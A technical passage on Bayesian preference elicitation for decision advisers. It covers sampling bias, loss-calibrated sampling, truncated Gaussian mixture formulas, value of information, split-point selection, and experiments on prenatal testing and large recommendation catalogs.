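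The bias matters more if the adviser wants to tell the user how good the chosen strategy is. Kleywegt and Shapiro recommend re-estimating that strategy's value with a larger set of fresh draws that weren't used to choose it. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, instead calculate an approximate correction, which avoids solving the problem repeatedly. This is useful when each solution takes a lot of computation, but fresh draws are simpler for most decision trees.

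Kleywegt and Shapiro also use the bias to check whether the sample was large enough. The adviser can make 20 independent sets of draws, solve the tree once for each, and average the estimated values of the 20 winning strategies. This average tends to be higher than the true value of the best strategy. Subtracting the chosen strategy's value on fresh draws from this average therefore gives an estimate that, on average, is at least as large as the loss from sampling error. The estimate does not include the loss from not knowing the user's true utilities.

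*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the winner's value from choosing the wrong option, and recommends choosing a correction that suits the decision maker's aim. For instance, subtracting the same amount from every strategy's score makes the reported value more accurate but cannot improve the choice.

### Sampling where the choice is sensitive

With ordinary sampling, most draws can be users for whom the choice hardly matters. Suppose option A gives 98 percent of possible users 0.01 more utility than option B, but gives the other 2 percent 0.9 less. Option B is better on average by 0.02 × 0.9 − 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0082. But a planner that averages over 100 draws will choose A if fewer than two of them are from the 2 percent, which happens about 40 percent of the time.

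Abbasnejad, Domke and Sanner (2015), in *Loss-Calibrated Monte Carlo Action Selection*, draw more often from cases in which the options differ greatly, then use importance weights to correct for this. They first show that the expected loss from sampling error lies between the probability of a wrong choice times the gap between the best and second-best options, and the same probability times the gap between the best and worst. They then derive an upper bound on that probability, which depends on the variance of the estimated differences between options. Minimizing the sum of these variances gives the sampling distribution

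*q*(*U*) ∝ *p*(*U*) · √(Σ (EU_U(*s*) − EU_U(*s′*))²),

where *p* is the posterior, EU_U(*s*) is the expected utility of strategy *s* under utility function *U*, and the sum covers all pairs of strategies. Each draw then gets a weight proportional to *p*/*q*.

With two options, *q* is proportional to the probability of a utility function times the size of the difference between the utilities it gives them. In the example, this product is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for the common kind of user and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for the rare kind, so about 65 percent of the draws come from the rare kind. After weighting, every draw counts equally for A or for B, so the program can choose the option with more draws in its favor. With 100 draws, it chooses A only about one time in a thousand.

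Abbasnejad and colleagues tested the method on uncertain physical conditions, including the temperatures at different points in a simulated power plant. With 100 temperatures and 200 draws, ordinary sampling never found the best action, while their method found it in some runs. In *Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning*, Abbasnejad (2017) explains that the same approach applies to draws of uncertain utility functions. He also acknowledges that the bounds are not very tight when there are more than two options.

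The formula requires computing the value of every strategy under each draw, which is impractical for a large tree. An adviser could first shortlist promising strategies with ordinary sampling, then use loss-calibrated sampling to choose among them. The program usually has to use a Markov chain to draw from *q*, and the derivation assumes independent draws, so a chain that mixes slowly can cancel the benefit. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) contrasts this method with target-aware Bayesian inference, which uses importance sampling to estimate expected utility itself. An adviser who has to report the chosen strategy's value should estimate it separately, because the best draws for choosing between two strategies may be poor for estimating the value of either.

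## Calculating mean utilities exactly from Gaussian mixtures

If the distribution over utility functions is a Gaussian, or a mixture of Gaussians that describes several groups of users, a formula can often give the mean utilities directly. Chajewska and colleagues noted in 2000 that this is much more efficient than sampling. They named the two kinds of integral involved but left out the details, which are short enough to give in full.

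### A Gaussian cut to an interval

Suppose an outcome's utility *u* follows a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the adviser knows that *u* lies between *a* and *b*. These may be the limits 0 and 1, or tighter limits set by the user's answers. Cutting the Gaussian removes the probability outside the interval and scales up the rest, so the new mean is

mean = ∫ *u* · *p*(*u*) d*u* / ∫ *p*(*u*) d*u*, with both integrals running from *a* to *b*.

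We can write *u* = μ + σ*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations from μ. In terms of *z*, the interval runs from α = (*a* − μ)/σ to β = (*b* − μ)/σ, and *z* has the density φ(*z*) = e^(−*z*²/2)/√(2π).

1. The bottom integral is the probability of the interval, *Z* = Φ(β) − Φ(α), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.
2. The top integral is μ*Z* plus σ times the integral of *z*φ(*z*). Since the slope of φ(*z*) is −*z*φ(*z*), that last integral is φ(α) − φ(β).
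3. Dividing the top by the bottom gives

mean = μ + σ · (φ(α) − φ(β)) / *Z*.

Burkardt (2014), in *The Truncated Normal Distribution*, lists an equivalent formula, along with one for the variance:

variance = σ² · [1 + (αφ(α) − βφ(β))/*Z* − ((φ(α) − φ(β))/*Z*)²].

Φ has no simple formula, but standard statistical software computes it to machine precision (Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien, 2011, *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*), so the means are exact in that sense.

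Take a side effect with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2. The limits 0 and 1 are at α = −3 and β = 2, so the mean utility is 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.0044 − 0.0540)/0.9759 = 0.590. It is slightly below 0.6 because the limit at 1 removes more probability than the limit at 0. The adviser then asks whether the user prefers the side effect for sure or a gamble with a 0.7 chance of full health. If the answer is certain to be accurate, it cuts the distribution at 0.7:

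| What the adviser knows | Probability | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.590 | 0.187 |
| User prefers the side effect (above 0.7) | 0.293 | 0.809 | 0.078 |
| User prefers the gamble (below 0.7) | 0.707 | 0.499 | 0.137 |

The average of the last two means, weighted by the probabilities of the two answers, is 0.293 × 0.809 + 0.707 × 0.499 = 0.590, the mean before the question. This equality always holds because the two answers divide up the same distribution. Checking it is a useful test of a program, since most coding errors will break it.

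If 10 percent of answers are mistaken, the adviser keeps both parts and changes their weights. After the user chooses the side effect, the upper part has weight 0.9 × 0.293 and the lower part 0.1 × 0.707, which are 79 and 21 percent of their total. The mean is then 0.79 × 0.809 + 0.21 × 0.499, or about 0.743.

Surprising answers can cause a rounding problem. If the interval runs from 9 to 10 standard deviations above μ, a computer working to 16 digits rounds both Φ(9) and Φ(10) to 1, so *Z* becomes zero and the formula fails. The program should instead calculate *Z* from the lower tail, as Φ(−9) − Φ(−10), because computers can store very small numbers accurately.

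### Mixtures of groups

In a mixture, the adviser applies the formula to each group and then updates the groups' shares. If group *g* has share θ_g, probability *Z*_g of falling in the interval, and mean *m*_g after the cut, then

mean = Σ θ_g*Z*_g*m*_g / Σ θ_g*Z*_g.

The new share of each group is θ_g*Z*_g divided by the sum in the denominator. This follows from Bayes' theorem because *Z*_g is the probability that a member of group g has a utility in the interval.

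Suppose two equally large groups have means of 0.3 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Interval | Lower group's share | Lower group's mean | Upper group's share | Upper group's mean | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.543 | 0.300 | 0.457 | 0.871 | 0.561 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.00004 | 0.723 | 0.99996 | 0.877 | 0.877 |
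| 0 to 0.7 | 0.978 | 0.300 | 0.022 | 0.663 | 0.308 |

The limit at 1 cuts off 16 percent of the upper group and almost none of the lower one. This lowers the upper group's mean and share, so the overall mean falls from 0.6 to 0.561. Truncating each group without updating the shares would give 0.586. If the user answers "above 0.7", they almost certainly belong to the upper group.

### Limits the data already obey

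Whether the adviser should apply the limits 0 and 1 in this way depends on where the Gaussians came from. The utilities of earlier users already lie between 0 and 1. When a program fits an ordinary Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, the fitted mean is their average, and so is the overall mean of a fitted mixture. If 0.6 is the average utility of earlier users, it is a better estimate for the next user than 0.561.

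Chajewska and Koller fitted ordinary Gaussians, and the later algorithm truncated them to the range from 0 to 1. The difference doesn't matter when almost no probability lies outside that range, as Chajewska and colleagues expected. In the two-group example, 8 percent of the probability lies outside it, which can change the advice. If surgery succeeded 58 percent of the time, the adviser should recommend medicine if the mean utility is 0.6 but surgery if it is 0.561.

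A better approach is to fit the cut distribution itself, choosing μ and σ so that the formulas reproduce the observed mean and standard deviation. For one Gaussian with σ = 0.2, a mean utility of 0.6 requires μ to be about 0.612. If the adviser knows the groups' shares from other evidence, such as a diagnosis, the limits at 0 and 1 shouldn't change them either. The user's answers should still change the shares, because they are new evidence about which group the user belongs to.

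### How an answer changes the means of other outcomes

An answer about one outcome can change another outcome's mean utility solely by changing the groups' shares. Suppose a second outcome has a mean utility of 0.5 in the lower group and 0.8 in the upper, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each, and is uncorrelated with the side effect within either group. With the shares from the second row of the table, its overall mean is 0.543 × 0.5 + 0.457 × 0.8 = 0.637. After the answer "above 0.7" about the side effect, this mean rises to 0.800.

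When utilities are also correlated within a group, the answer has a second effect. Let *X* be the utility the user was asked about and *Y* another utility, with correlation ρ. In a joint Gaussian,

*Y* = μ_Y + *s* · (*X* − μ_X) + remainder, where *s* = ρσ_Y/σ_X.

The remainder has mean zero and is independent of *X*, so an answer about *X* doesn't affect it. If we ignore the other limits, the mean of *Y* therefore changes by the regression slope *s* times the change in the mean of *X*.

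Suppose the side effect *X* has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, and *Y* has mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8 with *X*. The slope of *Y* on *X* is 0.8 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.4. The answer "above 0.7" raises the mean of *X* to 0.809, so the mean of *Y* becomes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.209 = 0.583. The standard deviation of *Y* falls from 0.1 to about 0.068. The changes in both means must be measured from the same distribution. If an adviser starts from the distribution after *X* is truncated to the range from 0 to 1, the initial means are 0.590 for *X* and 0.496 for *Y*, and the new mean of *Y* is again 0.583.

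Manjunath and Wilhelm (2012), in *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density*, correct a textbook version of this rule that is valid only when all the means are zero. In one example, the second of three variables is correlated with both of the others, but the first and third are uncorrelated. Truncating the first variable moves its mean from 0 to −0.210 and the second variable's mean from 0 to −0.229. The third variable's mean stays at 0, despite its correlation with the second. For an adviser, this means the effect of a single answer on an outcome's mean utility depends only on that outcome's correlation with the outcome in the question.

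Ignoring the other limits was safe for *Y* because 0 and 1 were both five standard deviations from its mean. If *Y* had mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.2 instead, the slope would be 0.8 and the rule would give 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.209 = 1.07, an impossible utility. Numerical integration within the limits of both outcomes gives *Y* a mean of about 0.91. It also lowers the mean of *X* from 0.809 to about 0.77, because very high values of *X* would usually occur with values of *Y* above 1.

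### Several cuts on correlated utilities

Manjunath and Wilhelm derive the exact mean for any number of correlated Gaussian variables, each with its own lower and upper limit:

mean of *Uᵢ* = μᵢ + Σₖ σᵢₖ · [*F*ₖ(*a*ₖ) − *F*ₖ(*b*ₖ)].

Here σᵢₖ is the covariance of utilities *i* and *k* before the cuts, and *F*ₖ(*x*) is the density of utility *k* at *x* after all the cuts. With only one utility, *F*(*a*) is φ(α)/(σ*Z*), and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

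*F*ₖ is hard to calculate because it depends on the probability that all the other utilities are within their limits when utility *k* is exactly at one of its own limits. In the prenatal problem, the utilities of the 108 outcomes have 216 limits, so the formula contains 216 of these densities. Each requires an integral over the other 107 utilities, and they all share a scaling factor that requires an integral over all 108.

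If the utilities are independent, each of these integrals is a product of one-variable probabilities. If they are correlated, the integrals don't factor this way, because the likely values of one utility depend on the values of the others. Even two correlated utilities have no simple formula for cuts at arbitrary points, only for special cases. For example, the probability that both are above their means is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which is 0.398 when the correlation ρ is 0.8.

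Numerical methods can handle a moderate number of utilities. *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* (2014) describes an exact decomposition in which the amount of computation grows factorially with the number of variables, and reports that Monte Carlo methods can handle more than ten variables. Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig (2019) write in *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* that most older methods can handle only a few tens of variables, and that a newer one is reported to work for up to about 100. Many of these methods use random or quasi-random points, so an "exact" calculation for a full prenatal model with correlations would involve sampling anyway.

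### Refitting a single Gaussian

Chajewska and colleagues needed an approximation to choose questions, because their method of finding the best question relies on the mean of every other utility being a linear function of the one in the question. This is true of a Gaussian, but not after an answer has truncated the Gaussian to what they call a "strip". Suppose the user has said that the side effect's utility is above 0.7, and the adviser is considering a question about *Y*. Low values of *Y* suggest a low utility for the side effect, but its mean can never fall below 0.7, so the mean is not a linear function of *Y*.

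They straightened it again by refitting a Gaussian after each answer:

1. Split the current Gaussian into a distribution for the utility in the question and a rule for the others given that utility. The rule consists of the regression slopes and the remainders.
2. Cut the first distribution according to the answer.
3. Replace the result with the Gaussian that fits it best, which by the usual criterion is the one with the same mean and variance.
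4. Combine this Gaussian with the old rule, which the answer has not changed.

For a mixture, they also updated the groups' shares by Bayes' rule, but still approximated the whole distribution by one Gaussian when choosing a question. Boutilier describes their method as sampling from the cut mixture and fitting a new one by expectation-maximization, which is more elaborate than the method in their paper.

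If the other limits are negligible, the refitted Gaussian has the correct means when the adviser first makes it, but errors appear with the next answer. After "above 0.7", the refitted Gaussian for the side effect has mean 0.809 and standard deviation 0.078, and it puts about 8 percent of its probability below 0.7, which the user has ruled out. If the user then says "above 0.8", the approximation gives a mean of about 0.86, compared with the exact value of 0.877. The first answer has changed the result, although it should have no effect because "above 0.8" already implies "above 0.7".

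A single Gaussian describes distinct groups much worse than a mixture does. For the groups centered on 0.3 and 0.9, the single Gaussian has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.30, so it puts about 26 percent of users between 0.5 and 0.7, where the mixture puts only 2.5 percent.

Chajewska and colleagues used the approximation only to choose questions, and always used the correct cut distribution to test whether to stop asking them. A bad fit could therefore waste the user's time with an uninformative question, but it would not directly distort the recommendation.

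### Keeping the pieces, or dropping some

Boutilier preferred to store the cut Gaussians themselves, which avoids repeated fitting and is exact given the prior, but the number of pieces grows.

The number of combinations doubles with every noisy answer only if each answer is about a different outcome. Ten answers about the same outcome divide its range into only 11 intervals. If utilities are uncorrelated within each group, the program can store the intervals for each outcome separately instead of listing the combinations, so ten answers about ten outcomes require only 20 intervals per group. For each group, it multiplies the probabilities of the answers and uses the product to update the group's share. The result is exact however many questions the user answers, and an answer about one outcome can still affect the others through the groups.

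With correlations, the program eventually has to reduce the number of pieces. The method that takes the least computation is to drop those with very little weight. If the dropped pieces have a total weight of ε, dropping them causes an expected loss of at most ε in an immediate decision, because the chosen strategy is the best one for the remaining pieces and falls short by at most 1, the whole range of utilities, for the dropped ones.

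Boutilier warns that pruning needs care because it may remove important possibilities. With error rates of 10 percent, one later answer can multiply a piece's odds by nine. Three favorable answers could therefore raise a piece's weight from 0.001 to 0.42, unless the program has already deleted it. Fitting a smaller mixture by expectation-maximization takes more computation, but Boutilier expects it to be more accurate when the number of pieces must be greatly reduced. His early experiments used only simple pruning.

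Those experiments also used uniform distributions instead of Gaussians. In each component, a utility is equally likely to be anywhere in some interval, so its mean is the midpoint, and an answer only moves one end of the interval. This makes the calculations easy. But a uniform distribution describes a real group crudely, so the adviser may need many of them to match the data.

### Approximating all the answers together

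*Expectation propagation* avoids some of the errors of refitting once per answer because it returns to earlier answers. It replaces each cut with a bell-shaped weight that makes values outside the interval less likely. The program then removes one of the weights, puts the true cut in its place, finds the resulting mean and variance with the one-variable formulas, and chooses a new weight that reproduces them. It repeats these steps until the weights stop changing.

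Cunningham and colleagues tested this as a way to calculate the probability that a Gaussian variable falls in a given region. It was highly accurate when each cut limited one variable, as the answer to a standard gamble does, though they also constructed cases of this kind where it failed. For cuts on combinations of variables, it was often accurate but could be almost arbitrarily wrong. An adviser should therefore compare the results with sampling before relying on them.

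Limits on combinations of variables are common in practice. A user's preference for one uncertain outcome over another limits the difference between the two utilities. In the factored model of Chajewska and Koller, every outcome's utility is a weighted sum of patterns, so even a standard gamble limits a combination of the weights. Manjunath and Wilhelm explain that a change of variables can often turn such limits into separate limits on each variable, but this requires an invertible matrix of coefficients. A factored model with 23 weights and 108 outcomes has far more limits than variables, so this method doesn't work.

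### Choosing between formulas and draws

The formulas are clearly better than sampling when utilities are uncorrelated within each group. They then need only one evaluation per outcome and group, while sampling needs tens of thousands of draws to guarantee an accuracy of 0.01. In the tests by Chajewska and colleagues, which used a single uncorrelated Gaussian, each answer changed the mean of only one outcome. The formulas also give the right weight to a rare group that a sampler might miss, even though its members are especially likely to give the observed answers.

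For a few correlated utilities, numerical integration can still be worthwhile. Manjunath and Wilhelm provided a program for the statistical language R and compared its results with 10,000 random draws in a two-variable example. The confidence intervals from sampling contained the exact values, but the researchers thought the estimates still varied substantially. From the variances they report, the standard errors were about 0.004 and 0.008. Utilities usually vary less than the variables in that example. With a standard deviation of 0.078, as for the side effect after the answer "above 0.7", 10,000 independent draws would have a standard error of only 0.0008.

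Sampling is better when many correlated utilities have limits that matter, or when the user has compared outcomes directly. Elliptical slice sampling can then estimate the means within each group, but it doesn't give the groups' new shares. To calculate those, the adviser needs the probability of all the answers together under each group's Gaussian, and this probability may be tiny.

Gessner and colleagues estimate such probabilities in stages. Their program first relaxes all the constraints until about half the draws satisfy them. It then samples from that larger region and tightens the constraints until about half the new draws satisfy them, repeating this until it reaches the true constraints. Next, it estimates the fraction of draws that satisfy each stage's constraints and multiplies the fractions together. It uses fresh draws for these estimates because reusing the draws that set the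 stages would bias the result. A probability of one in a million takes about 20 stages, since 2²⁰ is about a million, whereas ordinary sampling would need millions of draws to find a few successes.

An adviser who has to sample can still use the formulas to check the sampler. Setting the correlations to zero gives a version of the problem with known means. If the sampler does not reproduce those means, its code has an error or it has not run for long enough.

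## Measuring the expected loss and choosing the next question

Mean utilities are enough to pick a strategy, but they do not determine how much a user might lose by following it. In the choice between medicine and surgery without the blood test, the side effect has utility 0.3 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the adviser recommends surgery. A user who minds the side effect a lot loses nothing, because surgery is the better treatment. A user who minds it little would get 0.9 from medicine but gets 0.7 from surgery, a loss of 0.2. The *expected loss* is the average over both users, 0.1.

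An adviser who knew the user's utilities would achieve 0.7 for one kind of user and 0.9 for the other, or 0.8 on average. Surgery for everyone achieves 0.7, and the difference is again 0.1. In general, the expected loss of strategy *s* is

Σₖ qₖ · [max EUₖ(*s′*) − EUₖ(*s*)],

where the maximum is over all strategies *s′*.

The spread of a utility doesn't affect which strategy is best on average, but it can affect the expected loss. If the side effect's utility were equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.65, its mean would still be 0.6, but surgery would be best for both users and the loss would be zero.

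The expected loss also depends on how a user's utilities for different outcomes are correlated. The drug in the earlier example causes nausea or insomnia with equal probability and has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the alternative is worth 0.45 to everyone, so the adviser recommends the drug. If users who hate nausea also hate insomnia, the drug is worth 0.2 to half of all users, and the expected loss is 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.2) = 0.125. If each user hates one and tolerates the other, the drug is worth 0.5 to everyone and the expected loss is zero.

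### Estimating the loss and deciding when to stop

With many possible utility functions, the program can estimate the expected loss from random draws. For each sampled utility function, it solves the tree to find the highest expected utility that a user with that function could get, then subtracts the expected utility of the recommended strategy under the same function. It averages these differences over all the draws. This takes much more computation than finding the strategy, because the program must solve the tree once for every draw. The draws should be fresh, because reusing the ones used to choose the strategy makes the estimated loss too low on average.

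Chajewska and colleagues set the number of draws with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can be far from the true mean. For losses between 0 and 1, the inequality requires 200,000 draws to put the estimate within 0.005 of the true value with 95 percent confidence. This is far more than necessary when the average loss is small. If the losses average 0.02, their variance is below 0.02, so about 3,100 draws give a standard error of 0.0025, which is usually accurate enough.

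The algorithm stops asking questions once the expected loss falls below a threshold set in advance. This limits the average loss, but some users can still lose much more. With an expected loss of 0.02, as many as one user in ten could lose 0.2.

### What one question is worth

If the loss is still above the threshold, the adviser needs a way to compare possible questions. The *value of information* of a yes-or-no question is

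P(yes) · *V*(yes) + P(no) · *V*(no) − *V*(now),

where *V* is the expected utility of the best strategy given what the adviser knows at that point.

Suppose the adviser asks the user, whose utility for the side effect is either 0.3 or 0.9, to choose between the side effect for sure and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of full health. An accurate answer shows which utility the user has, which raises expected utility from 0.7 to 0.8, so the question is worth 0.1. No question can be worth more than the expected loss, because no answer can help more than knowing the whole utility function.

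If 10 percent of answers are wrong, an answer choosing the side effect raises medicine's mean utility to 0.84, and the adviser recommends medicine. After the other answer, the adviser recommends surgery, worth 0.7. The average over the two answers is 0.77, so the question is worth 0.07. If 40 percent of answers are wrong, surgery is best after either answer and the question is worth nothing.

A question with no value by itself can be useful as part of a series. In the last case the expected loss is still 0.1, and two answers in favor of the side effect would change the recommendation. Chajewska and colleagues evaluate one question at a time because considering every possible series takes too much computation.

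Boutilier points out that the utility of an outcome that cannot occur in the user's situation doesn't affect the decision, and that an adviser can safely ignore information that isn't worth the trouble of obtaining. The utility of a possible outcome may also matter very little. If utilities are independent and an outcome's probability differs by at most 0.01 between any two strategies, a question about its utility is worth at most 0.0025, because comparing two strategies multiplies that utility by the small difference in probability.

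The algorithm of Chajewska and colleagues chooses the most valuable question across all outcomes, uses the answer to update the distribution, and solves the tree again. It repeats these steps until the expected loss is below the threshold. Unlike an ordinary standard-gamble interview, it does not need to find indifference points, so it can switch to a different outcome after any answer.

### Finding the best split point

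The gamble's probability of the best outcome, which Chajewska and colleagues call the *split point*, can be any number from 0 to 1, so the program cannot try them all. Suppose every utility from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the side effect. The mean is 0.5, so surgery is best, and the expected loss is 0.045. If the user answers accurately, the value of the question depends on the split point:

| Split point | Probability that the utility is higher | Mean utility if it is higher | Value of the question |
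|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.025 |

The best split point is 0.7, where medicine and surgery are equally good, because the answer then eliminates the entire loss. The gamble in this question has the same odds as surgery, so the adviser is in effect asking which treatment the user prefers. Users with a utility close to 0.7 may give the wrong answer, but they lose little if they do. For example, someone with a utility of 0.72 who has surgery loses only 0.02.

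This approach also works for trees with many strategies. If utilities are independent and outcome *o* has utility *u*, the expected utility of strategy *s* is

P(*o* | *s*) · *u* + Σ P(*o′* | *s*) · (mean utility of *o′*),

where the sum covers all the other outcomes. This is a straight line in *u*, with a slope equal to the probability that the strategy leads to *o*. If the blood test is available, the strategies have these values:

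- Surgery whatever the result is worth 0.7.
- Surgery after a good result and medicine after a bad one is worth 0.45 + 0.5*u*.
- Medicine whatever the result is worth *u*.
- Medicine after a good result and surgery after a bad one is worth 0.25 + 0.5*u*.

When *u* is below 0.5, the best strategy is to have surgery whatever the result. When *u* is between 0.5 and 0.9, it is best to have surgery only after a good result, and when *u* is above 0.9, it is best to choose medicine whatever the result. Chajewska and colleagues call these three strategies *viable* because each is best for some value of *u*. Having surgery only after a bad result is never best.

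They prove that the most valuable split point is always one where the lines of two viable strategies cross. Suppose the adviser would follow one strategy if the utility is below the split point and another if it is above, and their lines cross somewhere else. Moving the split point to the crossing changes the strategy only for users whose utilities lie between the old point and the new one, and each of them gets the better of the two strategies. Choosing the strategies again then cannot lower the value and may raise it further.

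The three viable lines cross at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If all utilities are again equally likely, the results are:

| Split point | Best strategy if the utility is lower | Best strategy if it is higher | Average expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Surgery whatever the result (0.700) | Surgery only if the result is good (0.825) | 0.7625 |
| 0.7 | Surgery whatever the result (0.700) | Surgery only if the result is good (0.875) | 0.7525 |
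| 0.9 | Surgery whatever the result (0.700) | Medicine whatever the result (0.950) | 0.7250 |

The best expected utility before the question is 0.7, so splitting at 0.5 is worth 0.0625 and reduces the expected loss from 0.065 to 0.0025. The program can rule out splitting at 0.7 without calculating its value, because the lines of the two strategies in that row cross at 0.5. It can also rule out splitting at 0.9, because the lines in that row cross at 0.7.

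With *n* viable strategies, there may be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crossings, but the program has to consider at most 2*n* − 1 of them. As the split point rises, so does the mean utility on each side of it, so the best strategy on either side can change only to one with a steeper line. Each side therefore has at most *n* − 1 changes, which gives at most 2*n* − 1 different pairs of strategies, each with one crossing.

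The size of the tree also limits the number of viable strategies. We can see this by working back from the leaves and graphing the best achievable value at each node as a function of *u*. A leaf's graph is a single straight line. At a chance node, the program averages the graphs of the branches, and the average bends only where one of those graphs does. At a decision node, the program takes the highest value at each point, and no line can be highest over two separate intervals. So a node's graph never has more straight pieces than its branches have in total, and the number of viable strategies is at most the number of leaves. Chajewska and colleagues give a slightly looser limit, the number of nodes. A test with ten possible results and three treatments allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, but if each treatment has one outcome, the tree has only 30 leaves, so at most 30 strategies are viable.

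The same search works for correlated utilities, because each strategy's value is still a straight line under the Gaussian that Chajewska and colleagues refitted after each answer.

### The prenatal experiment

Chajewska and colleagues tested the algorithm on the utility functions of the 51 women from the prenatal study, using a decision model with 108 outcomes. In the model, a woman decides which test to have, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy. CVS and amniocentesis both increase the risk of miscarriage. CVS increases it more, but it is more accurate and gives a result earlier.

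The researchers used *five-fold cross-validation*. They divided the utility functions into five sets, estimated the prior from four of them, and tested the algorithm on the fifth. The prior was a Gaussian with no correlations. They ran separate tests for every age of the mother, since age changes the probabilities in the tree. The women did not take part in new interviews, so their recorded utilities determined the answers. The ranges in this table cover the different ages:

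| | Looser stopping threshold | Tighter stopping threshold (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss after the last question | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The 1998 method, which assigned each woman to a group, needed many more questions than the new algorithm. Its average loss was similar to the new algorithm's loss at the looser threshold and much larger than the new algorithm's loss at the tighter one.

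Most questions were also easy to answer. The distance between the split point and the woman's indifference point averaged 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second, 0.13 for the third and 0.21 over 20 questions. Chajewska and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract a penalty for each question, with a larger penalty near the indifference point and a smaller one for a second question in a row about the same outcome.

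The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the algorithm tended to ask too many questions. But the largest losses are worrying because the utility scale runs from the woman's death to a healthy birth. A loss of 0.28 is as bad as exchanging a 28 percent chance of a healthy birth for a 28 percent chance of her death, and even a loss of 0.02 is equivalent to a 2 percent chance of death. A doctor who takes the scale literally would want a much lower threshold, which would mean more questions.

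The experiment also could not measure the effect of mistaken answers, because the simulated answers always matched the recorded utilities. Most of the 108 utilities in the test must themselves have been estimates, because each woman had rated only 22 outcomes. The data came from *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, a 1997 study by Miriam Kuppermann and colleagues that surveyed 121 pregnant women choosing between CVS and amniocentesis. Kuppermann's team could not easily predict a woman's score for a whole sequence of events from her scores for its parts, so estimates built from parts may be poor.

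### Questions in larger problems

Braziunas and Boutilier applied the one-question approach to renting a car. Their problem had 26 attributes, nearly 62 billion possible configurations and a factored utility function with 378 parameters. They assumed the parameters were independent, so an answer about one parameter left the means of the others unchanged. This let the program find the most valuable question in about a second. The best split point was again where two options had equal value.

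The tests used three kinds of prior, with 30 simulated users for each. After 50 questions, the method had reduced the average shortfall in utility by at least half. Questions about randomly chosen parts of the utility function reduced it by at most 20 percent, even after 100 questions. These random questions used the mean utility as the split point, so either answer was reasonably likely, but many probably mattered little to which car was best. After an average of 20 to 30 questions, no single question had any value, and the method switched to random ones.

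An adviser can also show the user several real options and ask which one they prefer. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) showed that if users choose accurately, the best set of options to ask about is also the best shortlist to recommend.

In the travel agent's problem, for example, the range scale gives each beach hotel a mean utility of 0.6 and the Grand, the only hotel with a pool, 0.4. The top two options are therefore both beach hotels, and the agent learns nothing about pools from the client's choice between them. A shortlist of these two is worth only 0.6, since a client who wants a pool gets nothing from either. A shortlist of the Grand and one beach hotel is worth 1, because every client finds what they want. The agent also learns from the client's choice which feature matters.

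The general argument starts with any set of options that the adviser might use as a question. Each possible answer would lead the adviser to recommend an option, and these recommended options form a new set. A user who can choose freely from the new set does at least as well as one who answers the question and accepts the recommendation, so for every question there is a shortlist worth at least as much. Using a shortlist as a question is also worth at least as much as offering it as a final choice, because after the user chooses, the adviser can recommend that option or a better one.

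*Query iteration* uses this argument as a search method. The program starts with a set of options, replaces it with the options it would recommend after each possible answer, and repeats this until the set stops changing. In a problem with 506 options, Viappiani and Boutilier report that an exact search for the best question took two weeks, while query iteration took 0.05 seconds. Query iteration can stop at a set that is not the best, so the starting set matters. If users are more likely to make mistakes when options are close in value, the best shortlist is still a nearly optimal question.

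### Gradient methods for large catalogs

Query iteration still has to score every item in the catalog at each step, and a catalog of a million items contains about 500 billion possible pairs. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, avoid searching through the items while designing the question. They describe each item by a list of numbers, such as learned features of a book, and assume that a user's utility is a weighted sum of them. The program then works in three steps:

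1. Invent two or more items with arbitrary features, and calculate the value of asking sampled users to choose among them.
2. Change the features gradually in the direction that increases this value fastest.
3. For each possible answer, find the real item with the highest expected utility, and use these items in the question.

The last step is better than replacing each invented item with the most similar real one, because the two real items could then differ only in ways that don't matter.

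The researchers tested several versions on simulated users who sometimes made mistakes. With 5,000 artificial items, whose utilities were not limited to the range from 0 to 1, one version needed five questions to reduce the average loss from 10.45 to 1, while query iteration needed seven. With 1,682 films, both methods needed six questions to reduce the loss by about 90 percent. The best methods needed half as many questions when users chose among five films instead of two.

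The film test also showed the weakness of looking only one question ahead. An exhaustive search for the most valuable pair reduced loss the most over the first two questions but did not stay ahead after that. Another method that considered only pairs from the five films with the highest expected utility had the best first question but needed nine questions in all.

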